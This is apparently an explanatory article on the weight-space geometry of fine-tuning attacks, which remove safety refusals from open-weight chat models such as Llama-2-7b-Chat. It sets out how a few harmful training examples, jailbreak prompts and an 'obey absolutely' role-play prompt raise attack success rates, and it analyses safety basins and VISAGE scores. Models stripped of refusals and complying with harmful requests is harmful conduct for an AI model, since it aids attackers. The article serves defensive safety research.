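# Weight-space geometry of safety loss under fine-tuning attacks

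## Weights, updates and how their directions are compared

A large language model computes its output using a long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, and any later training changes them. Weight-space geometry treats each list of weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and each training run as a move from one point to another, with a length and a direction. Llama-2-7b-Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, is a point in a space of about seven billion dimensions.

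Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for help with fraud, malware and the like. A short further training run can remove those refusals and leave the model's other abilities largely intact. A geometric analysis examines how far such a run moves the weights, in which directions, and whether it undoes the change that safety training made or bypasses that change while leaving it in place. The answers matter for several proposed defences, which try to protect particular directions in weight space on the assumption that the model's safety depends on them.

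### Three models and two differences

The base model is the model after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. The aligned model is the released chat or instruct version, which the developer has trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The attacked model is the aligned model after yet more training has removed its refusals. Subtracting one list of weights from another, entry by entry, gives two differences:

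Δ_align = aligned weights − base weights

Δ_attack = attacked weights − aligned weights

The subtraction makes sense because all three models share one architecture, so the millionth weight does the same job in each.

The alignment difference Δ_align contains everything that post-training changed, including chat format, tone and instruction following. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, therefore also computed a narrower difference. They trained base models only on the safe replies in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and subtracted the base weights from the resulting weights. This training also has to teach the base model to answer prompts, so the narrower difference isolates safety more cleanly than Δ_align, but not completely.

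Weights are also organized into matrices, several per layer, and each matrix transforms the vectors that pass through it. Researchers can count how many independent directions a change uses within each matrix, whereas the single long vector gives only one length and one angle for the whole model.

### What a fine-tuning attack does

A fine-tuning attack is ordinary training on examples that pair a request with the reply the attacker wants. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote it as a search for the weight change Δθ that minimises

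Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the aligned weights, uᵢ for the user's request, sᵢ for the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and aᵢ for the target reply. Δ_attack is the value of Δθ at the end of the run. The formula has no term for the base model or for the path that safety training took. With billions of weights and a handful of examples, many different weight changes would lower the sum, and the one that training produces can only be identified by measurement.

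Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful examples for five gradient steps, each of which adjusts all the weights once. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data and had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. Training on fifty examples raised it to 80.3%, and using a hundred did not raise it further. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%, but outside researchers cannot study the geometry of that attack because the model's weights are not public.

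Fine-tuning on harmless data, known as benign fine-tuning, also weakened safety. One pass over Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised the Llama model's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%. Qi and colleagues read the five-step result as a sign that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes", which is a guess about the weights based on the model's behaviour. Five steps suggest that the weights moved a short distance, but they don't show the direction.

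### How to score an attack

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it in a form that brings out two choices behind the number:

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some attempt t ≤ K ]

There are n requests qᵢ. The reply to qᵢ on attempt t is yᵢₜ, and J is a judge that returns 1 for a success. The first choice is K, the number of attempts per request, because more attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, at least one of ninety independent attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. Work on weights mostly avoids this problem. Qi and colleagues turned off the randomness in the model's replies, as did Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*.

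The judge is harder to get right. The simplest one checks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without them as a success. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and measured an ASR of 96.0% with keyword matching but 2.7% with a language-model judge. Many of the replies they inspected had only translated the request back into English.

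Those attacks used prompts, but fine-tuned models pose the same problem, since training changes how a model phrases things. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that keyword matching misses some of these models' refusals, and that how many it misses varies with the model's style. Keyword matching can err in either direction. For GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, Qi and colleagues measured 77% by keywords and 89% by GPT-4; after fine-tuning on Alpaca, the figures were 45% and 32%. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a prompt attack that scored lower on Claude Haiku than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (24% against 40%) but higher under a ChatGPT judge (64% against 36%). A ten-point gap between two papers that use different judges is therefore weak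 evidence of a real difference.

Some newer work replaces the yes-or-no count with StrongREJECT, a graded score. The judge marks whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1 or 0) and rates its specificity s and convincingness c from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

A compliant reply with ratings of 4 and 5 scores 0.875, and a refusal scores 0.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. For every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74 on this scale while lowering the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. In a smaller follow-up, Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, reached 0.86 after LoRA training (a compact form of fine-tuning) on 64 harmful examples. The limit on lost ability also matters for geometry. Without it, the settings that maximised harmfulness cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro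 accuracy from 59% to 18%, and weight changes large enough to do that much damage reveal little about where in the weights the model's refusals were encoded.

The ten-example version of the attack also still works. *RefusalGuard* (2026) applied it to Google's Gemma-2-2B and measured an attack success rate (ASR) above 0.70 on all three of the paper's safety benchmarks.

### Length, angle and rank

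The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, (3, 4) has norm 5. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is calculated the same way from its entries, so flattening the matrix into a vector doesn't change its norm. An update's norm means little unless it is compared with the norm of the weights. For this reason, Peng and colleagues scaled their random directions when they mapped "safety basins", the regions around an aligned model where it still refuses harmful requests after random changes to its weights. They gave each layer's direction the same norm as that layer's weights, so a step of 0.1 moved each layer by a tenth of its norm.

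Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths. It is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, the cosine similarity of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is about 0.71.

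The projection of one vector onto another is the part of the first that lies along the second. Projecting (3, 4) onto (1, 0) gives (3, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 4). The squared length of (3, 4) is 25, which splits into 9 and 16, so 36% of it lies along (1, 0). This fraction is the square of the cosine between the two vectors, which is 0.6. A cosine of 0.1 therefore means that only 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

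The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. A matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has rank 1, because the second row repeats the first. A matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has rank 2. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, ordered by size. For the second matrix the two parts are

3 × [½ ½; ½ ½] + 1 × [½ −½; −½ ½]

where the semicolon separates rows. The multipliers 3 and 1 are the singular values, and their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm, 10.

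Rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small, so noise can make an update look full rank. Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the largest squared singular value, corrects for this. Here it is 10/9, or about 1.11, because one of the two directions dominates. But stable rank can also hide many small directions. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 2, even though the hundred small directions account for half of its squared Frobenius norm.

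LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits the rank of each matrix's update in advance by building the update as the product of a narrow matrix and a wide one. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 1) gives a rank-1 matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An attack that uses LoRA is low-rank by construction, so its low rank by itself is not a finding about safety. A successful LoRA attack does show that changing a few directions per matrix is enough to weaken safety.

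### The chance level of a cosine

Two random vectors in a space of billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas in two dimensions they can form any angle. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains this by rotating the unit sphere until one vector points to the north pole. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is then the other vector's height above the equator, and in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator.

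The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. The n squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n. For large n a single coordinate follows a bell curve almost exactly, and the mean absolute value of a bell curve around zero is √(2/π), about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Hence

expected |cosine| ≈ √(2/(πn))

Peng and colleagues and *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) both give this formula but leave out the word "absolute", which is needed because the signed cosine averages zero. The formula gives about 0.00001 for seven billion weights and 0.0002 for a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, so the baseline depends on how many weights are compared.

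The cosine between two weight updates has to be judged against the values that random directions would produce. In a model with seven billion weights, a cosine of 0.01 is roughly a thousand times what chance would typically give. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that the probability of two random directions deviating from perpendicular by more than a given angle shrinks exponentially with the dimension, so a value of 0.01 is practically impossible by chance at this size. The overlap is still very small, since the component of one update along the other accounts for only one ten-thousandth of its squared length.

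The similarity between two updates can also easily exceed chance. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* found that training paths lie in very few dimensions, and that a random direction captures almost none of their movement. Two runs that start from the same model may change the same sensitive weights whatever the training data, and so share a direction that has nothing to do with safety. A stricter control is to compare updates from different training runs. Ponkshe and colleagues do this with useful, harmful and safety updates, and also include purely random directions.

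### A case in three dimensions

Suppose the base model is at the origin and alignment moves it by Δ_align = (1, 0, 0). An attack then adds Δ_attack = (−0.1, 0.9, 0) to the aligned model. The exact reverse of alignment would be −Δ_align = (−1, 0, 0). The inner product of this reversal with the attack update is 0.1, and the attack update has norm 0.91, so the cosine between them is 0.11.

The reversal fraction asks how much of the earlier change the attack has cancelled:

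reversal fraction = −(Δ_attack · Δ_align) / ‖Δ_align‖²

In this case it is 0.1. It equals the cosine with −Δ_align multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths, so the two measures can come apart, as other attacks on the same aligned model show:

| Δ_attack | Cosine with −Δ_align | Reversal fraction | Distance from base afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.11 | 0.1 | 1.27 |
| (−0.05, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
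| (−1, 9, 0) | 0.11 | 1 | 9 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The attack in the second row moves the weights straight back toward the base model but stops before reaching it. The attack in the third row cancels the whole alignment difference, yet leaves the weights nine times as far from the base model as the aligned model was. Both numbers are therefore needed to describe where an attack moves the weights.

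In three dimensions, a cosine of 0.11 is no evidence that two directions are related. Cai and colleagues' formula for the angle between random directions makes every cosine from −1 to 1 equally likely in three dimensions, with a mean absolute value of 0.5. For two updates of a seven-billion-weight model, a cosine of 0.11 would be more than ten thousand times the mean absolute value expected by chance.

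There are two competing explanations of how an attack works. In the first, the attack reverses safety training. Δ_attack points along −Δ_align, and refusals disappear because the model is returning to a state that never had them. In the second, the attack reaches unsafe behaviour by another route, mostly along the second axis of the example. Nine tenths of the alignment difference then remains in the weights, and the attacked model is in a part of weight space that neither of its predecessors occupied.

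The pictures are harder to tell apart than the toy case suggests, because Δ_align contains much besides safety. Suppose the safety part made up 1% of its squared length. An attack that cancelled only that part would have a cosine of just 0.1 with −Δ_align and a reversal fraction of 0.01, even though it had completely reversed the safety training. Low values are therefore evidence against a full return to the base model, but they don't rule out a reversal of the safety part alone.

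The base model isn't always unsafe, either. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to base and aligned versions of several models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 47.5% of them and the aligned version 96.0%. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5%, perhaps because developers now filter pretraining data or add safety examples to it, and the aligned version refused 100%. An attack that returned this Qwen model to its base weights would leave nearly all of those refusals in place, so an attack that removes them must move the model to different weights.

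## Safety under random changes to the weights

The simplest way to measure how far a model's weights can move before its refusals fail is to move them in a random direction and test the model along the way. A random direction is unrelated to safety training or to any attack, so it gives a baseline for judging the effects of training. Peng and colleagues did this in 2024 with four open-weight chat models. Each model kept refusing harmful requests across a wide range of changes, then stopped refusing within a short further distance. They called this range the safety basin, and several later studies of fine-tuning attacks have adopted the term and their plotting method.

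### Plotting a safety landscape

To choose a direction, Peng and colleagues draw one number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for every weight in the model. They then rescale the resulting direction d separately in each layer i, so that it has the same norm as the layer's own weights θᵢ:

d̂ᵢ = ‖θᵢ‖ · dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖

Finally they move the model along this direction by a factor α and measure its safety S, usually the ASR:

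f(α) = S(θ + α d̂)

Without the rescaling, the same value of α could badly damage a layer with small weights but barely affect a layer with large ones, and basin widths would not be comparable between models.

A second random direction turns the curve into a surface:

f(α, β) = S(θ + α d̂₁ + β d̂₂)

The two random directions are already almost perpendicular, so they need no correction for overlap.

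Peng and colleagues also use the formula to examine the line between two models. The direction is then the difference θ′ − θ, so α = 0 is the first model and α = 1 is the second. For a surface through three models, they take the differences between the first model and each of the others, subtract from the second difference its projection onto the first, and rescale the remainder to the first difference's length. In these interpolation plots, α is a fraction of one particular update rather than of the weights' own norm, as it is in the random plots.

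Every point on a plot requires a complete safety test. The model answers the first 80 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, and a program searches the replies for refusal phrases. At 20 steps per axis, one curve takes about 1,600 replies and one surface about 32,000, which is why the test uses so few prompts and a simple phrase search.

### The shape of the basin

The four models were Llama-2-7b-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, all from 2023 or early 2024. As the random changes to each model's weights get larger, the attack success rate (ASR) stays at about the level of the unmodified model, then rises almost like a step. The flat region, or basin, differs in depth and width between models.

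Peng and colleagues print sample replies from Llama-2-7b-Chat at five points along one random direction. One prompt is a simple sum about a startup's spending, and the other asks for a tutorial on creating and spreading viruses:

| α | Reply to the sum | Reply to the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| −0.25 | Correct | Complies |
| 0 | Correct | Refuses |
| 0.25 | Calls the question unclear | Refuses |
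| 0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |

At α = −0.25 the model no longer refuses but still gets the arithmetic right, so the rise in ASR there isn't just a symptom of a broken model. At 0.25 the model still refuses but gets the arithmetic wrong. Moving the same distance in opposite directions can therefore have quite different effects, so a single width describes a basin only roughly. Peng and colleagues also measured fluency on 80 general chat prompts, using perplexity (a score that rises as text becomes less predictable). Perplexity stayed low until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. Models between the edge of the basin and that point write fluently but no longer refuse reliably.

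The curve had a similar shape when Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, replaced the keyword search. The shape was also similar with a second set of harmful requests, which covers eleven uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit.

A flat region also appeared along the line from the Llama-2-7b base model to its chat version. The ASR was much lower at the chat end, and models near that end were as safe as the chat model. Peng and colleagues found this surprising, because the ease of fine-tuning attacks had suggested that a small change to an aligned model's weights in any direction might make it unsafe.

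### Errors in keyword scoring

The keyword judge makes two opposite errors on these plots. One is that it counts the nonsense at α = ±0.5 as successful attacks, because nonsense contains no refusal phrase. The high plateau outside the basin therefore includes both models that would help an attacker and models that produce only nonsense. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue for tying safety scores to capability in a related case, fine-tuned models.

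The keyword search made the opposite error on the Llama-2 base model. Given the chat model's prompt format, the base model often repeated the system prompt, which instructs the assistant to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content. The search counted the repetition as a refusal, so the base model appeared safer than it was. Peng and colleagues noticed this and plotted a second curve with no chat format. Weight noise could cause the same error in a chat model if the damaged model starts repeating its instructions, which would make the basin look wider or deeper than it is.

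They defend the choice of judge by citing Qi and colleagues, who found that keyword matching and GPT-4 largely agree. Those two judges differed by 12 and 13 points on fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which would hardly matter for a jump from near 0% to near 100% but would matter a great deal when comparing two models that are four points apart.

### Comparison with other abilities

Peng and colleagues argue that the basin shape is specific to safety. They moved Llama-2-7b-Chat along one random direction and tested it on abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy changed gradually, with no flat region, and followed a different curve in each subject. In the abstract, they describe ability as peaking at the original weights (α = 0), but accuracy in algebra also peaked at α = 0.2, and accuracy in foreign policy was slightly higher at 0.15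 than at 0.

The comparison between exam accuracy and ASR is weaker than it looks. Guessing on a four-option exam earns 25%, so accuracy has little room to fall in subjects where the model starts close to that score. The accuracy axis in Peng and colleagues' slides also runs only from 20% to 60%, while the ASR axis runs from 0% to 100%. A pass/fail score can make a gradual change look sudden, and refusal is closer to all-or-nothing than exam accuracy over many questions.

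A later paper, *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, reports basins for mathematics and coding as well as safety. Random changes to the weights leave performance nearly untouched within a basin, but performance collapses outside it. According to the paper, pretraining creates a basin of basic abilities, and alignment training then forms basins for specific ones. This contradicts the claim that only safety has basins. It also suggests that a safety basin may reflect a general tolerance to noise in large trained networks, rather than a property specific to refusals. The paper also reports that the landscape is sharp in worst-case directions, which random sampling would almost never hit.

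Both studies found that larger models are more resilient to random changes to their weights. The basin of Llama-2-13b-Chat is wider than that of the 7b version, though this compares only two models from one family. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* describes resilience to random changes as growing steadily with scale.

### The VISAGE score

To compare models, Peng and colleagues reduce a landscape to one number, which they call VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation). It is the average safety margin, meaning the gap between the worst possible score S_max and the measured one:

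VISAGE = E[ S_max − S(α) ], with α drawn evenly from −a to a, subject to S(α) < S_max

S_max is 100 when safety is measured by attack success rate (ASR). They set a = 0.5 because the models are completely broken beyond that, and they average the result over three random directions. In a trial with eight directions, the average over three was close enough to the final average.

A made-up curve shows how the score works:

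| α | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 to 0.2 (five points) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Margin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 each | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The margins add up to 600. Taken literally, the condition S(α) < S_max excludes the four points where the ASR is 100, so the score is the average over the remaining seven, 600/7, or 85.7. Averaging over all eleven points would give 54.5.

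If the basin is one step wider on each side, so that the ASR is 0 from −0.3 to 0.3, 60 at −0.4 and 40 at 0.4, the score rises only from 85.7 to 88.9, while the average over all eleven points rises from 54.5 to 72.7. With the condition in place, VISAGE mostly measures the basin's depth and depends little on its width. Peng and colleagues describe it as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work. Their published scores also fit this reading. Llama-2-7b-Chat scores 85.32, and an average over the whole range could hardly reach that figure if the model produces nonsense beyond about ±0.4 and the judge counts nonsense as a successful attack.

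This is a drawback in a score meant to measure the risk from fine-tuning. If an attack works by moving the weights out of the region where the model is safe, the distance to the edge of that region should matter more than how safe the model is inside it.

### System prompts and jailbreaks

The basin depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues computed VISAGE for six models under different system prompts: the model's own default, none, a role-play prompt telling it to obey the user absolutely, and Llama-2's default, which stresses safety. Rounded to one decimal place, the scores were:

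| Model | None | Role-play | Own default | Llama-2's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 80.7 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81.1 | 78.4 | – | 90.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 20.8 | 52.7 | 74.1 | 85.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 82.0 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 56.1 | 77.1 | 82.0 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.6 | 81.6 | 77.4 | 81.6 |

The weights are the same across each row, yet the first Mistral model's score ranges from 21 to 86. Llama-2's score barely changes, which suggests that its refusals depend less on being told to refuse. Peng and colleagues conclude that Llama-2's prompt improves safety in every model. This is true compared with no prompt, but compared with the models' own default prompts, it lowered Mistral v0.2's score by eight points and Vicuna v1.3's by two. Some of its apparent benefit could also come from damaged models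 repeating it, since this is the prompt that caused errors in the keyword search.

For Vicuna with no system prompt, the original weights were a local peak of ASR, so small random changes made refusals more common. Jailbreak prompts, which attackers craft to get past refusals, gave a similar result. Of six such prompts that had worked against Llama-2-7b-Chat, four still worked on the unmodified model, and some slightly perturbed versions of the model resisted better. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense if jailbreak prompts exploit details of the exact weights. It also means that even if ASR stays low and flat near the original weights for plain harmful requests, it may not do so for every kind of request.

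### Fine-tuning out of the basin

The link to fine-tuning attacks rests on an experiment with two of the models. Peng and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples for five epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data. In a further run they trained each model on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples for ten epochs. The table gives the ASR in percent, by keyword search:

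| Training examples | Llama-2, 80 prompts | Llama-2, 520 prompts | Vicuna, 80 prompts | Vicuna, 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 harmful | 90.0 | 85.2 | 95.0 | 89.2 |
| 50 harmful | 91.3 | 90.2 | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| 100 harmful | 100.0 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| 100 harmful + 100 safe | 0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Peng and colleagues report VISAGE scores of 85.32 for Llama-2 and 73.26 for Vicuna. They read the results as support for VISAGE because the model with the higher score ended with the lower ASR. After ten examples, the difference in ASR is only four points on the full set of prompts, and Vicuna had started 2.3 points higher. Llama-2's ASR rose 85.0 points from its starting value and Vicuna's rose 86.7. After a hundred examples, Llama-2 had gained slightly more than Vicuna, 95.2 points against 94.2. If the 520 prompts are treated as a random sample, the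 standard error of the four-point difference is about two points, excluding any variation due to the choice of the ten training examples. With only two models, the results would also match the VISAGE ranking by chance half the time.

The VISAGE score of 73.26 for Vicuna is doubtful too. The comparison of system prompts lists 77.37 for the same model under its default prompt. The paper's overview figure shows eight scores, apparently a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional score for each model, and 73.26 seems to be Llama-2's two-dimensional score there. The Vicuna entry therefore looks like a copying error. Using 77.37 instead would narrow the gap from twelve points to eight and leave the order unchanged.

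Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples for five epochs and saved the weights after each one. They projected these checkpoints onto the line from the aligned model to the final attacked one, because a random direction would have captured almost none of the movement. The model moved further from its starting point with each epoch, and the last checkpoints lay outside the safe region on the plotted surface.

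The plot shows that the attacked model lies outside a connected safe region around the aligned one, but it can't show that training crossed the same edge that random noise reaches. The projection discards all movement off the line, and distances are in units of the attack update, so the width of the basin measured with random noise can't be marked on the plot. Width may also depend heavily on direction. The "narrow safety basin" in *AsFT* (2025), for example, is much longer along the alignment difference than along the direction of harmful training. *HarmRLVR* (2025) plotted landscapes along random directions around attacked models and found that the original model's wide basin had almost completely flattened into a plateau of high ASR.

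The run with safe examples mixed in ended with an ASR of 0.2% for Llama-2 and 1.2% for Vicuna, below Vicuna's starting value. On the surface through the aligned model and the two trained ones, the mixed run's model stays inside the basin. Peng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves safety as long as the model stays in the basin. On its own, this is close to a definition, because the basin is the region where ASR is low. The comparison with the harmful run is more informative. The mixed run had twice the examples and twice the epochs, so the model processed four times as many examples and still refused harmful requests. Evidently the amount of training doesn't determine whether a model leaves the basin. The more likely cause is the content of the data, which influences the direction of the update.

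### VISAGE as a predictor

A score that predicted fine-tuning damage in advance would help developers who release weights. Later papers have computed VISAGE on newer models, but mostly to measure damage after training.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a test in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions. Each run used 3,000 examples, picked at random or by gradient norm, which measures how strongly an example would change the weights. In a separate experiment, they trained each model on four harmless tasks in sequence. They classified the replies with Llama Guard 3, a newer version of Meta's classifier, so keyword errors don't arise.

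| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE before training | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| ASR before training | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| ASR after random examples | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| ASR after high-gradient examples | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| ASR after moderate-gradient examples | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Average ASR over four tasks in sequence | 36.7% | 44.2% |

If VISAGE predicted resilience, Qwen should have ended up safer, but its final ASR was higher in all three single-task comparisons and lower only in the four-task sequence. The gap between the models in that sequence is smaller than either reported standard deviation (13.6 and 22.5 points). Bach and colleagues also set the range a separately for each model, so the two VISAGE scores average over different distances, which makes the models harder to compare. They write that models with higher initial scores need more harmful data before their safety breaks,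 but they report no measurements to support this, and their own runs used harmless data.

Within a single model, the score does track safety. Qwen's VISAGE fell from 78.5 to 65.5, 57.0 and 48.8 as its ASR rose from 2.1% to 5.8%, 12.7% and 18.4%, and Llama's figures follow the same order. Part of the drop is automatic, because the score includes the ASR at and near the unperturbed weights. But if ASR had risen across the whole floor of Qwen's basin by the same 16 points as at its centre, the score would have dropped by about 16 points, and it dropped by 30. Training on high-gradient examples therefore also made the model less tolerant of further random changes, which an ordinary safety test would miss.

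*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses VISAGE in the same way. After one pass over Dolly with LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.1. Two existing defences raised the score to 28.8 and 32.1, and the paper's own repair method raised it to 56.1. The 2026 paper reports 57.0 for the same model after training on random Dolly examples, but it used a smaller sample and different settings, so VISAGE scores from different papers are not interchangeable. There may also be little difference between models for VISAGE to predict. In the 2025 experiments, the share of harmful replies after the same harmless run was 25.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 24.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21.4% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

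Final ASRs are also close together in the harmful runs, where both of Peng and colleagues' models ended above 95%. A more sensitive test would fix the range a for all models and record how many harmful examples or training steps it takes to make each model's refusals fail.

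## Why harmful training leaves the safe region so quickly

Llama-2-7b-Chat still refused a harmful request after random noise a quarter the size of its weights was added to them. But after Qi and colleagues trained the same model for five steps, it gave fully harmful replies half the time. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) starts from a null model in which fine-tuning moves the weights in random directions. Fine-tuning should then rarely harm safety, but in practice it often does, and within a few steps. The paper also cites a study in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect. Some weight changes must therefore damage safety far more than others of the same size.

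### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen, Dong and colleagues compared such changes directly in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (2025), which they revised for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. Like Peng and colleagues, they plot a score J as the weights move from θ to θ + αδ along a direction δ.

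The "most-case" landscape uses a random direction δ, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. It is called "most-case" because almost all random directions were found to give about the same curve. The "worst-case" landscape uses gradients to search for the most damaging direction. The "fine-tuning-case" landscape uses the direction from the model's weights before training to its weights after training.

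These directions start out with very different lengths, so the plots would not be comparable without a correction. A random δ in d dimensions has a length of about √d, which is 84,000 for seven billion weights. Chen and colleagues stretch the other directions to match:

δ = √d · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the original direction. A given α now represents the same distance on every plot. At α = 0.003, the model has moved about 251 units, whether by noise or by training. Peng and colleagues scaled their noise to the size of each layer, so the α values in the two papers are not directly comparable.

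Basins along random directions appear as models get larger, and they widen with further growth. Chen and colleagues also ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B, using noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01 on each weight. They conclude with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions stay within a strict basin, where noise causes essentially no loss. Drawing 44 safe directions in a row would be enough to support this claim, because the chance of doing so if only 90% of directions were safe is 0.9⁴⁴, just under 1%.

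The value of σ in that test is doubtful. The paper also gives it as 0.003 and as 0.03, and the model's coding score has already dropped to zero at α = 0.006, so a basin at 0.01 can't include coding. The paper gives the basin's radius as about 251, which equals 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, so that measurement probably used σ = 0.003.

Not every aligned model tolerates noise well. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that standard safety alignment can fail under simple changes such as weight noise, activation noise and quantization (storing weights at lower precision). Tolerance to random noise therefore needs to be measured for each model and noise level.

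In the worst-case direction, the landscape is sharp for every model, with almost no basin. Fine-tuning directions fall between the random and worst-case directions. Benign fine-tuning behaves most like a random move, and adversarial fine-tuning, the paper's name for a fine-tuning attack, behaves most like the worst case. Along the adversarial direction, safety collapses while mathematics, coding and general ability hold up. The abstract of *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* says that adversarial fine-tuning rapidly degrades "model capabilities", which is too broad, because the direction is close to the worst case only for refusals.

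The result for benign training is harder to generalise. Chen and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities as long as it stays within the basin. But one pass over the harmless Alpaca data was enough to weaken Llama-2's refusals, while a random update of similar length would have had no measurable effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested the common explanation that a few unusual examples in a harmless dataset weaken safety, by training separately on the benign examples ranked highest by gradient, those ranked lowest and a random selection. All three broke safety to a similar degree. In Bach and colleagues' 2026 runs on Dolly, however, the selection made a large difference to the final ASR. Removing the most suspicious examples did not make benign training as harmless as noise in either paper.

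### The length of an attack

Chen and colleagues report an attack update of length 0.071. The basin's radius in random directions is about 251, so the attack left the safe region after moving the weights about 1/3,500 as far as random noise can move them without leaving it.

They do not give the norm of the weights themselves, but we can estimate it roughly. If a typical weight is about 0.02, a common size in models of this kind, seven billion of them have a norm of about 1,700. The table adds an upper estimate for a five-step attack that trains all the weights, assuming a learning rate of 0.00001 and the widely used Adam optimizer, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step.

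| Change | Length | Share of the weights' norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack measured by Chen and colleagues | 0.071 | 0.004% |
| Five Adam steps, all in the same direction | 4.2 | 0.25% |
| Basin radius in random directions | 251 | 15% |

The basin's width of 15% is of the same order as the widths Peng and colleagues found with their layer-by-layer scaling. The second row suggests that 0.071 is a short distance even for an attack, and that other attacks may move the weights tens of times farther. Even those distances would be a small fraction of what the model tolerates in a random direction.

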